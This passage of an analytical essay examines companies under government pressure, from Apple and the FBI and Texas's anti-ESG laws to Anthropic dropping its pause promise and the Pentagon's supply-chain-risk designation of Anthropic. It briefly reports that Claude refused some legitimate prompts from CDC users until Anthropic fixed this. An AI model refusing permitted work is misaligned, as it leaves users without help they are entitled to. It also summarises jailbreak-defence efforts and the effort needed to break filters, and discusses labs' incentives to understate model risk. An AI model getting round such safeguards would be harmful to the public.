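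The government had a respectable case. It had a warrant, the phone's owner agreed to the search, and the user was a dead terrorist whose contacts might matter. It argued that no company should be able to put a device beyond the reach of a court, and accused Apple of protecting its brand. Apple replied that the software the government wanted would work on other phones once it existed, and that courts and foreign governments would then ask for it repeatedly. The Manhattan district attorney supported that prediction when he said his office had 175 locked iPhones it wanted opened.

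Apple refused in an open letter and asked the court to cancel the order. Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, called for a boycott. A Pew Research Center survey found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it shouldn't. But Apple's competitors Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon joined a brief supporting it. The same precedent would have covered their own products, so they had more to gain from Apple's victory than from winning over a few of its customers. A lab might hope for similar allies if it refuses a demand that could be made of any lab, but Google's experience suggests it can't count on them if it refuses a profitable contract.

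At the end of February, a judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request about an iPhone in a drug case. The day before the March hearing in the California case, the Justice Department asked for a delay because someone had offered another way to unlock that phone. A week later it announced that it had unlocked the phone, and it dropped the case. No higher court ever ruled on whether the government could compel Apple to write the software.

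Apple faced targeted pressure and came through it with legal fees and some weeks of hostile publicity. Its refusal didn't protect the data on that phone, but Apple achieved its stated aim of not creating a tool that would weaken every iPhone.

Apple had some advantages that an AI lab might lack. The FBI needed a court's help, so Apple could argue its case before facing any penalty. Apple also sold mainly to the public, so the government had no large contract to cancel. And an outside firm could unlock the phone, which removed the practical reason for pressing Apple. But some officials seem to have wanted the precedent more than the data. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the head of the FBI unit working on the phone had been unhappy when colleagues found a vendor who could open it, because that ended the case against Apple. With such officials in charge, a government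 may keep pressing a company long after it could have got what it wanted elsewhere.

### Texas and the banks' climate pledges

Texas was willing to put pressure on financial companies over their climate policies even if its towns had to pay for it. By 2021, many large banks and investment firms had promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. That year Texas passed Senate Bill 13, which barred state funds from investing in financial companies that "boycott" energy companies, and barred public bodies from signing most large contracts with them. A related law barred such contracts with companies that discriminate against the gun industry, but didn't bar investing in them. Supporters of Senate Bill 13 argued that a state that depends largely on oil and gas shouldn't give its business to firms that were trying to cut off that industry's funding.

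Texas cities and school districts borrow by selling bonds to banks, which resell them to investors. After the laws took effect, five of the largest banks in that business left the Texas market. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2022) found that borrowing costs rose for borrowers that had relied heavily on those five banks, relative to those that hadn't, and that auctions of new bonds drew fewer bids. The paper estimated that Texas borrowers would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on the $32 billion they borrowed in the first eight months, or about 1% to 1.7% of the sum borrowed.

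The estimate covers both laws, and several of the banks were at least as worried about the one on guns, so it can't be attributed to the climate dispute alone. Still, it is good evidence that a government may punish a company even when it needs that company's services. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to press a lab, the government itself suffered the consequences. In Texas, local taxpayers paid the interest, not the legislators who wanted to make an example of the banks, and the amounts were too small and spread out for most taxpayers to notice. An official who bars the military from using a lab's model is in much the same position if soldiers and analysts, rather than the official, have to work with a worse substitute.

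In August 2022 the Texas comptroller, Glenn Hegar, published a list of ten companies that he judged to be boycotting energy firms, including the asset manager BlackRock. That October, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest US banks about their membership of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group set up in 2021. In March 2024 a Texas school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock, less than a thousandth of the money the company managed.

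Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance in December 2024, a month after Trump won re-election, and the other five big US banks had left by 7 January. Banks in Canada, Britain and Switzerland left over the following months, and in October 2025 the remaining members voted to close the alliance. Making their promises together should have protected members from losing business to one another. But membership also made a bank easy to identify and open to claims that it was colluding with competitors. Once Goldman Sachs had left, each remaining American bank was more exposed.

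It is hard to judge how much of this Texas caused. High energy prices had made fossil fuel lending more attractive, and the banks were also preparing for a hostile federal government. The pledges may also have cost the banks little. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to the industries they planned to decarbonise any more than banks without them. If so, the banks came under targeted pressure over promises that had changed little and done almost nothing for the climate. They could also leave the alliance easily, since they lost only a label and hardly had to change their lending. BlackRock left a similar group for asset managers in January 2025, and Hegar took the company off his list in June.

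## The pause promise in Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

The banks dropped their climate pledges after officials began punishing them for making such pledges. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, in February 2026, it blamed competition instead. In the 29 months the promise was in force, Anthropic widened the exceptions to it and built some of the safeguards it called for, but never announced a pause under it.

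### How the wording changed

The proposal for safety frameworks included an escape clause from the start. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls the proposal he helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop in 2023. It allowed a developer to keep scaling if the developer thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had run out of other ways to stop them. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

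Anthropic's first version, published that September, had a much narrower exception. According to GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help prevent it. A competitor that merely ran fewer safety tests would not have qualified.

In October 2024, version 2.0 extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. Anthropic put this in a footnote, and few people outside the company seem to have considered it important.

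In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time, because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices make biological weapons. Version 3.0 of the policy followed on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready at a threshold | Anthropic pauses training or release | No promise to pause |
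| Level 3 safeguards, already in place | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights | Required at the next level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Reporting | Mostly model by model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

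Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had in place, but GovAI points out that the company changed its default for future ones. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without restoring the pause trigger, and it still listed version 3.4 as current in early December. The revisions did change some thresholds. In February, a model met the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lowers the required damage to the scale of COVID-19 but raises the required level of help. The model must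 now be able to stand in for the few world-class specialists a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit.

### What Anthropic feared

Anthropic's main argument for the change was its forecast that if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the policy is evidence that Anthropic feared losing ground, but not that any rival had taken advantage of the promise.

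In the danger Anthropic described, rivals carry on as they would have anyway. The careful lab's losses therefore come from keeping its own commitment, not from rivals exploiting it.

Karnofsky went further, predicting that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a lone pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He wrote that it would energise them and probably help them raise money and hire. That would be a rival response, which some of the race models also predict when a leader lets laggards back into contention. But Karnofsky declined to name the companies and gave no examples, so readers have to rely on his judgment. He knows the industry well, but he was also defending a change he had spent a year pushing for.

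He also had another reason for wanting to stay ahead, which was that he thought a leading lab could more credibly propose that everyone slow down, just as a winning player can more credibly offer a draw. If the lab lost its lead by pausing, its case for a general pause would also be weaker.

The 2024 exception already covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so if Anthropic had worried only about being overtaken, it could have kept the exception and waited. The exception didn't cover Anthropic reaching a threshold first, and Mowshowitz thought it was arguably in the lead by then. A leader that paused would have had to wait until a rival nearly caught up before it could use the exception, losing most of its lead in the meantime. Removing the promise let Anthropic protect its lead as well as its place among the top labs.

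Karnofsky gave two reasons for not holding the clause in reserve. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for what the company could achieve and one for what would make the risks low. And if Anthropic invoked the clause and nobody was alarmed, other developers would learn that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy openly, before Anthropic needed to. Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to revise the policy early, but he thought that endorsing the logic of the race would still make other labs less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

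### A motive not to declare a threshold crossed

Karnofsky's other main argument was that the promise was distorting Anthropic's view of its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, for instance by dramatically speeding up AI research, the company would have to stop or slow down, which he thought would damage it severely for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready in time. He didn't think his colleagues had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

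This kind of pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear, and it usually is. Anthropic explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after adopting the level 3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In such a situation, evaluators who would rather not trigger a pause can avoid it without lying, by asking for one more study.

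A lab with a pause trigger both makes the promise and measures whether the trigger has been met. The more a pause would hurt the lab, the less outsiders can trust its measurement. Schelling's house buyer doesn't have this problem, because anyone can see what he paid for the house. The problem is a real drawback of a firm promise, and it arises even if rivals and governments do nothing.

One commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that if staff felt pressure to play down danger, that should cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. The commenter added that the conflict between profit and caution would only grow, and that Anthropic had responded by committing itself to less. Karnofsky replied that people often feel pressure not to admit a mistake, and that this doesn't mean an organisation is badly run.

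Anthropic could instead have let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky favoured outside review, but he thought suitable reviewers were scarce. Many nonprofits that might do the job have social ties to Anthropic's staff, who could also become major donors. Version 3.0 therefore requires outside review only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted its report. GovAI concluded that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" in the meantime, and suggested that the company could help independent reviewers get started by promising to use them.

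### Was it ever a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in a way it couldn't later back out of. Some also told him that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. He had answered for years that no AI company could protect its models from such hackers without drastic sacrifices, and that Anthropic would eventually change its standards. By his account, they dismissed him as someone who didn't understand security.

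Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had been describing what it said at the time, not predicting that it would stay the same. Habryka compared this to a website that promises a user it will never share private messages, then uses a clause that lets it rewrite its privacy policy and shares them a week later. He argued that if Anthropic can drop a commitment whenever it no longer likes the result, the condition that really matters is whether its leaders want to pause.

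Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, pointed out that people need commitments for when circumstances are unfavourable. He said that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran AI safety researcher, said that as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to do something expensive for safety "renege as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he could think of was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to get an ethics board from Google, which then broke its side of the bargain.

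If these critics are right, the promise worked to Anthropic's advantage, which is the reverse of the usual worry about exploitation. Anthropic gained recruits and goodwill from the promise while it was a small burden, and gave it up before it could become a large one. The losers were people who had taken jobs or held back criticism because of the promise, and perhaps the public, if any government had put off regulation because of it.

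Anthropic's defenders conceded much of this. Drake Thomas, an employee, wrote that he and colleagues had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, which "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism". He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but he thought Hubinger's remark was a bad example. He also questioned whether the promise had made regulation less likely, since its purpose was to show lawmakers a practice that worked. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it had given. He guessed that some people had relied on it, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

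He was less apologetic about the main charge, writing that he had never seen a unilateral pause as a core goal of such policies. In his view, the goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators something to build on, and create agreement about the risks. He wanted people to judge a revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening was dishonourable, because nobody can foresee which commitments will still make sense in a few years. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, since he had begun pushing for this change in February 2025 and it had taken a year.

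If undoing a promise takes a year of internal argument, that delay would protect it against a sudden demand from a minister or an investor. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, so a promise that could be undone in one would give little assurance when it mattered.

The promise had some effect while it lasted. Karnofsky credits it with getting many separate teams to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Habryka, however, thought anybody serious could still break the models' defences in about ten hours. A researcher behind one well-known jailbreak replied that that jailbreak involved chemical weapons, which the special filters didn't cover, and that a later break of the biology filters had taken about 40 hours' work and been fixed. This suggests that the defences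 are useful against amateurs but wouldn't stop a determined team.

GovAI's assessment was mixed. Its researchers were initially rather negative about dropping the pause promise, because breaking it would have brought bad publicity and perhaps regulators, and without it Anthropic was more likely to release a model that posed unacceptable risks. They thought a report of high risk would cause less alarm than a pause. They became more favorable partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it wasn't going to, it could either invoke the exception, which would tempt it to play down the risk it was adding, or drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred as the more honest option. They also valued the new reports, especially on models in use only inside the company, but thought Anthropic could easily have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing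 for its safety goals.

Some of those goals are now in a separate list, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic publishes but doesn't treat as binding. One was to build an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company did this in October 2026, almost three months early. So a company can meet a safety goal without threatening to stop training if it fails. But Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and judged the result itself.

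### Competition and the other explanations

Competition, a lack of regulation, unattainable security targets and commercial interest could each lead a lab to drop a pause promise before it had to keep it. The removal alone therefore doesn't show which was responsible, though the details offer a little evidence.

The security explanation fits well with what Anthropic kept and what it dropped. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built at reasonable cost and stopped promising the ones it didn't know how to build. To show how hard the later safeguards would be, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had called SL5, the highest of its security standards, "currently not possible". But the standard in version 3.0's industry recommendations is SL4, one step lower, so the quotation supports Anthropic's case less directly than it seems to. Karnofsky estimated that protection from state-backed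 attackers would require a pause of possibly several years, or security so strict that it would slow the company just as much.

Even if he's right, a lab can keep a promise to pause when the security target is unattainable. If it can't protect its next model, it can decline to train it, as Anthropic had promised to do. The security problem explains why a pause would have been long, but the explanation for why Anthropic wouldn't accept a long pause still has to involve competition from rivals or the need for revenue.

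Regulation would have mattered because it could have stopped Anthropic's rivals too. Anthropic said it had known from the beginning that some of the later safeguards would probably be impossible for any company to achieve alone, and had hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards. This makes the change easier to understand, but it also supports the critics, since few people who heard that Anthropic would pause alone can have known how much it was counting on others. Karnofsky said the lack of regulation was not new in 2026 and did not prompt the revision.

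GovAI argued that a company that blames the lack of collective action should campaign harder for laws. Anthropic had recently given $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and by November its chief executive was asking for much more. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also urged the federal government to pause AI training. These appeals make the regulatory explanation more believable than it was in February.

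Commercial interest is the hardest to separate from competition, because a lab that falls behind also loses money. Karnofsky said he wanted Anthropic to weigh safety against business needs because a lab that gave business almost no weight wouldn't stay competitive. One commenter on his post noted that Anthropic's leaders would become extremely rich when the company went public. But money can't be the whole explanation if Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay that nothing obliges it to make, as it did in November 2026. Amodei said that delay could run past January if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at serious cost, but six weeks with a rising share price is a weak test of that.

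Rivals' progress probably influenced the decision. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. This belief was thus common among people running competing labs, all of whom stood to benefit from it. But they mainly feared that others would keep going. Only Karnofsky gives much weight to the possibility that others would speed up because Anthropic had stopped.

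### The Pentagon's ultimatum the same week

The timing makes government pressure another possible cause. The week Anthropic released version 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday to relax its limits on military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* puts the ultimatum and the new policy on the same day. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, quote a source who called the two unrelated. Gizmodo reports in *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal the same thing, but found the claim hard to believe.

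The denial is plausible. Thomas said that staff had been discussing a policy of this kind since January 2025 and had seen drafts close to the final version for at least three months. The Pentagon was also objecting to something else, Anthropic's refusal to let Claude control weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic kept both refusals when it changed the RSP. However, Mowshowitz learned that the board had approved the new version only "very recently", so the dispute might have affected the timing of its publication, though there is no good evidence that it changed the content.

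Washington's influence was more general. Anthropic named an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons, along with unclear evidence about risk and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. An administration that declines to regulate makes it harder for one lab to be careful, but it isn't pressuring that lab specifically.

### Whether other labs followed

GovAI feared that some companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding the new reports. It is still unclear whether any did, and it may be hard to tell from the wording of their policies alone, because a lab can keep a pause clause it has no intention of using. Karnofsky thought little would be lost if others did follow Anthropic, since he didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. He had also stopped expecting labs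 to compete over the text of their policies, and now hoped that a few would do good work and the rest would feel pressure to match the parts outsiders could see.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. Other labs also have a reason to remove such thresholds that is unrelated to Anthropic's example. One commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that California and New York now require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so labs may prefer to promise less in them.

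## A government punishes a refusal: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it kept two limits on the military's use of Claude, although keeping them carried much greater immediate risk than keeping the promise would have. The Pentagon had been trying to remove those limits since the previous autumn. When Anthropic refused, the government punished the company with measures that went well beyond switching to other suppliers.

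Much of the evidence is public because the dispute went to court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

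Anthropic gave the military looser rules than it gave the public. By January 2026 the military's rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Fortune (2026) reported that the contract also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, a ban that may have been among the restrictions Anthropic offered to drop.

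The limits were only contractual terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it depended on the military to follow them.

### From a demand to a ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording in a tone that Lin found respectful throughout.

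On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The argument then became public. Amodei published an essay calling for hard limits on the abuse of AI by democracies, newspapers reported both sides' positions, and Hegseth said the department wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Another quarrel arose after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to this use. The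 evidence doesn't show what the executive was worried about.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that he had many other vendors, and that none of them would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

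Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. "Department of War" is the administration's new name for the Defense Department.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Michael's four-page memo justifying the decision was dated the following Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination a day later.

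Hegseth had used two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that one is a narrow statute on defence procurement, while the other applies across federal purchasing. Challenges to their use go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| Measure | What it forbade | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | All federal use of Anthropic's technology, after a phase-out | The California court blocked it |
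| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even outside military work | The California court blocked it, and the government concedes that no statute authorised it |
| Designation under section 3252, the defence procurement law | Supplying national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor | The California court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Use of Claude in the department's systems, by the department or its contractors | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

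The formal designations are narrower than the announcements. Government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for other customers. Under a general licence, contractors could even use it to write military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary for contractors. But a cautious company may limit its use of Claude more than the law requires. After Anthropic lost its appeal, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

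### The government's case

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can outlaw a kind of surveillance or refuse to fund a weapon, but neither has that kind of control over a private company's terms of service. The officials accountable to the public for the armed forces should therefore decide whether a lawful use of AI is wise. An unelected supplier that decides for itself whether to allow some lawful uses takes over part of that decision.

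The practical side of this argument is that terms that look clear in an office may be unclear during an operation. An officer using AI to pick targets may not know how much human supervision keeps a weapon from counting as autonomous, and the company may interpret the rule differently. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander can't sensibly plan an operation that depends on a supplier answering the phone. If several suppliers won such terms, the military would also have to keep track of which models it could use for which tasks.

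The government also argued that it would depend on a company that could change the product. Anthropic influences what Claude will agree to do each time it trains a new version, and nobody can fully check the result by inspecting the model. The appeals court noted that Claude had already turned down work from government users more than once, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

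This worry applies even if Anthropic is honest. A company that believes a use of its model is wrong has a reason to train the model to avoid it, and the military's tests might miss this behavior if it appears only in rare situations. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

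The government also said it used a designation because ending the contract would remove Anthropic only as a direct supplier. Other contractors could still build Claude into what they sold the military. Lin answered that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to deal with unwanted subcontractors.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and may choose suppliers that share its outlook. He claimed only the right to decide what Anthropic would sell, and offered to help the department move to another provider.

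His two refusals rest on different grounds. His objection to autonomous weapons was that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He didn't rule the weapons out permanently, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but the department had not accepted.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across a whole population. Permission for "all lawful uses" would therefore include practices that legislators had no reason to consider when they wrote the rules.

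The weapons refusal is easier to defend than the surveillance refusal against the charge that Anthropic was overruling elected officials. A maker knows more about its product's faults than a buyer does, and the refusal can end when the faults are fixed. The surveillance refusal depends partly on Anthropic's view of what the law should be. A company may still decline to sell on that basis, but the government has a better reason to resent it.

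On dependency, Anthropic replied that once it delivers a model to the military, it can't see, alter or switch off that model. It can only offer a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before approving. The government did not contest this in court. It dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model of its kind, so its remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic.

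At its strongest, the government's argument mainly supports buying a different model. It doesn't justify making the Federal Housing Finance Agency stop using Claude, or barring a company that sells boots to the army from using it for its accounts. The Pentagon had also said that it didn't intend to use Claude for either of the refused purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over who had the right to decide how Claude could be used, and no immediate military need was at stake.

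### Two courts and two definitions

On 26 March, less than four weeks after Trump's announcement, Lin suspended the measures before her. The D.C. Circuit court of appeals refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

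On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the penalty, and that the penalty was harsh enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway.

Lin found the motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk was growing partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin didn't believe this, because Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.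 She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

The designation failed on other grounds too. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, so openly insisting on a contract term didn't qualify. The department had not given Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand or seriously considered milder measures. Its rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

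The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that this doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivering it, but this didn't help its case because the department would need new versions. Katsas added that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless because the company had later put its case to the department and lost.

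Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that on the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

The two rulings are compatible on the definitions, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. They conflict over motive. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it favoured more regulation of AI. Lin focused mostly on different speech, Anthropic's public complaints about the negotiation. The department may have been indifferent to Anthropic's views on regulation and still have punished it more severely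 for complaining publicly.

Henderson seems to have the better argument on the definition. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so if open refusals count as manipulation, the Secretary could apply the law to any of these labs. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested it had other threats in mind.

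On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In August the same court had decided that the government must normally notify a company before labelling it a Chinese military company. That decision may help Anthropic's argument about notice.

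The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He noted that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### What set it off

The two refusals alone can't have caused the punishment, since the Pentagon had accepted them for two years while clearing Anthropic for classified work and praising Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon changed what it wanted from suppliers, and in January Hegseth applied the new requirement to all AI contracts. That requirement therefore started the dispute, and Anthropic would have faced it even if the company had never discussed its limits in public.

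The public quarrel may explain why the punishment went far beyond losing the contract. Hegseth first threatened a designation after weeks of press coverage, and he and Trump carried out the threat the day after Amodei's statement. But Amodei announced his refusal in that statement, so we can't tell from the timing whether they were reacting to the refusal or to its publication.

The other evidence is mixed. In his memo, Michael attributed the growing risk first to Anthropic's insistence on its terms, then to its supposed demand for a role in approving operations, and only then to its behaviour in the press. That order supports the appeals court's explanation. The insults and the speed fit Lin's explanation better, because a department worried about sabotage would normally investigate before announcing its conclusion.

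Lin is less convincing when she reads a government filing as an admission that Anthropic couldn't have escaped the penalties by accepting the Pentagon's terms, because Hegseth had offered that escape on 24 February. A quiet refusal would probably still have lost Anthropic its military business. It is harder to say whether it would also have led to a designation, though the ban on all dealings with contractors looks like an act of anger.

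The promise also made it harder for Amodei to give in. Anthropic told the court that abandoning the limits would contradict its founding purpose, and Amodei had told employees and customers much the same. Schelling thought this kind of commitment could deter a threat, but Hegseth either didn't believe it or didn't mind a refusal.

### Compliance or a warning to others

The government wanted compliance at first. It negotiated for months, set a deadline and threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models. Michael was still sending contract language on 4 March.

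But Trump and Hegseth also made a public show of the punishment. Hegseth called his decision final before his staff had written the justification for it, and his order to contractors went far beyond what was needed to protect military systems. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, presumably to warn other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her their members feared similar treatment.

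Different people within the government may also have held the two aims. Lin described negotiators working towards a contract while their superiors prepared a punishment. She thought the department might quietly have made a deal once it had punished Anthropic in public. A lab in that position can't protect itself just by satisfying the negotiators.

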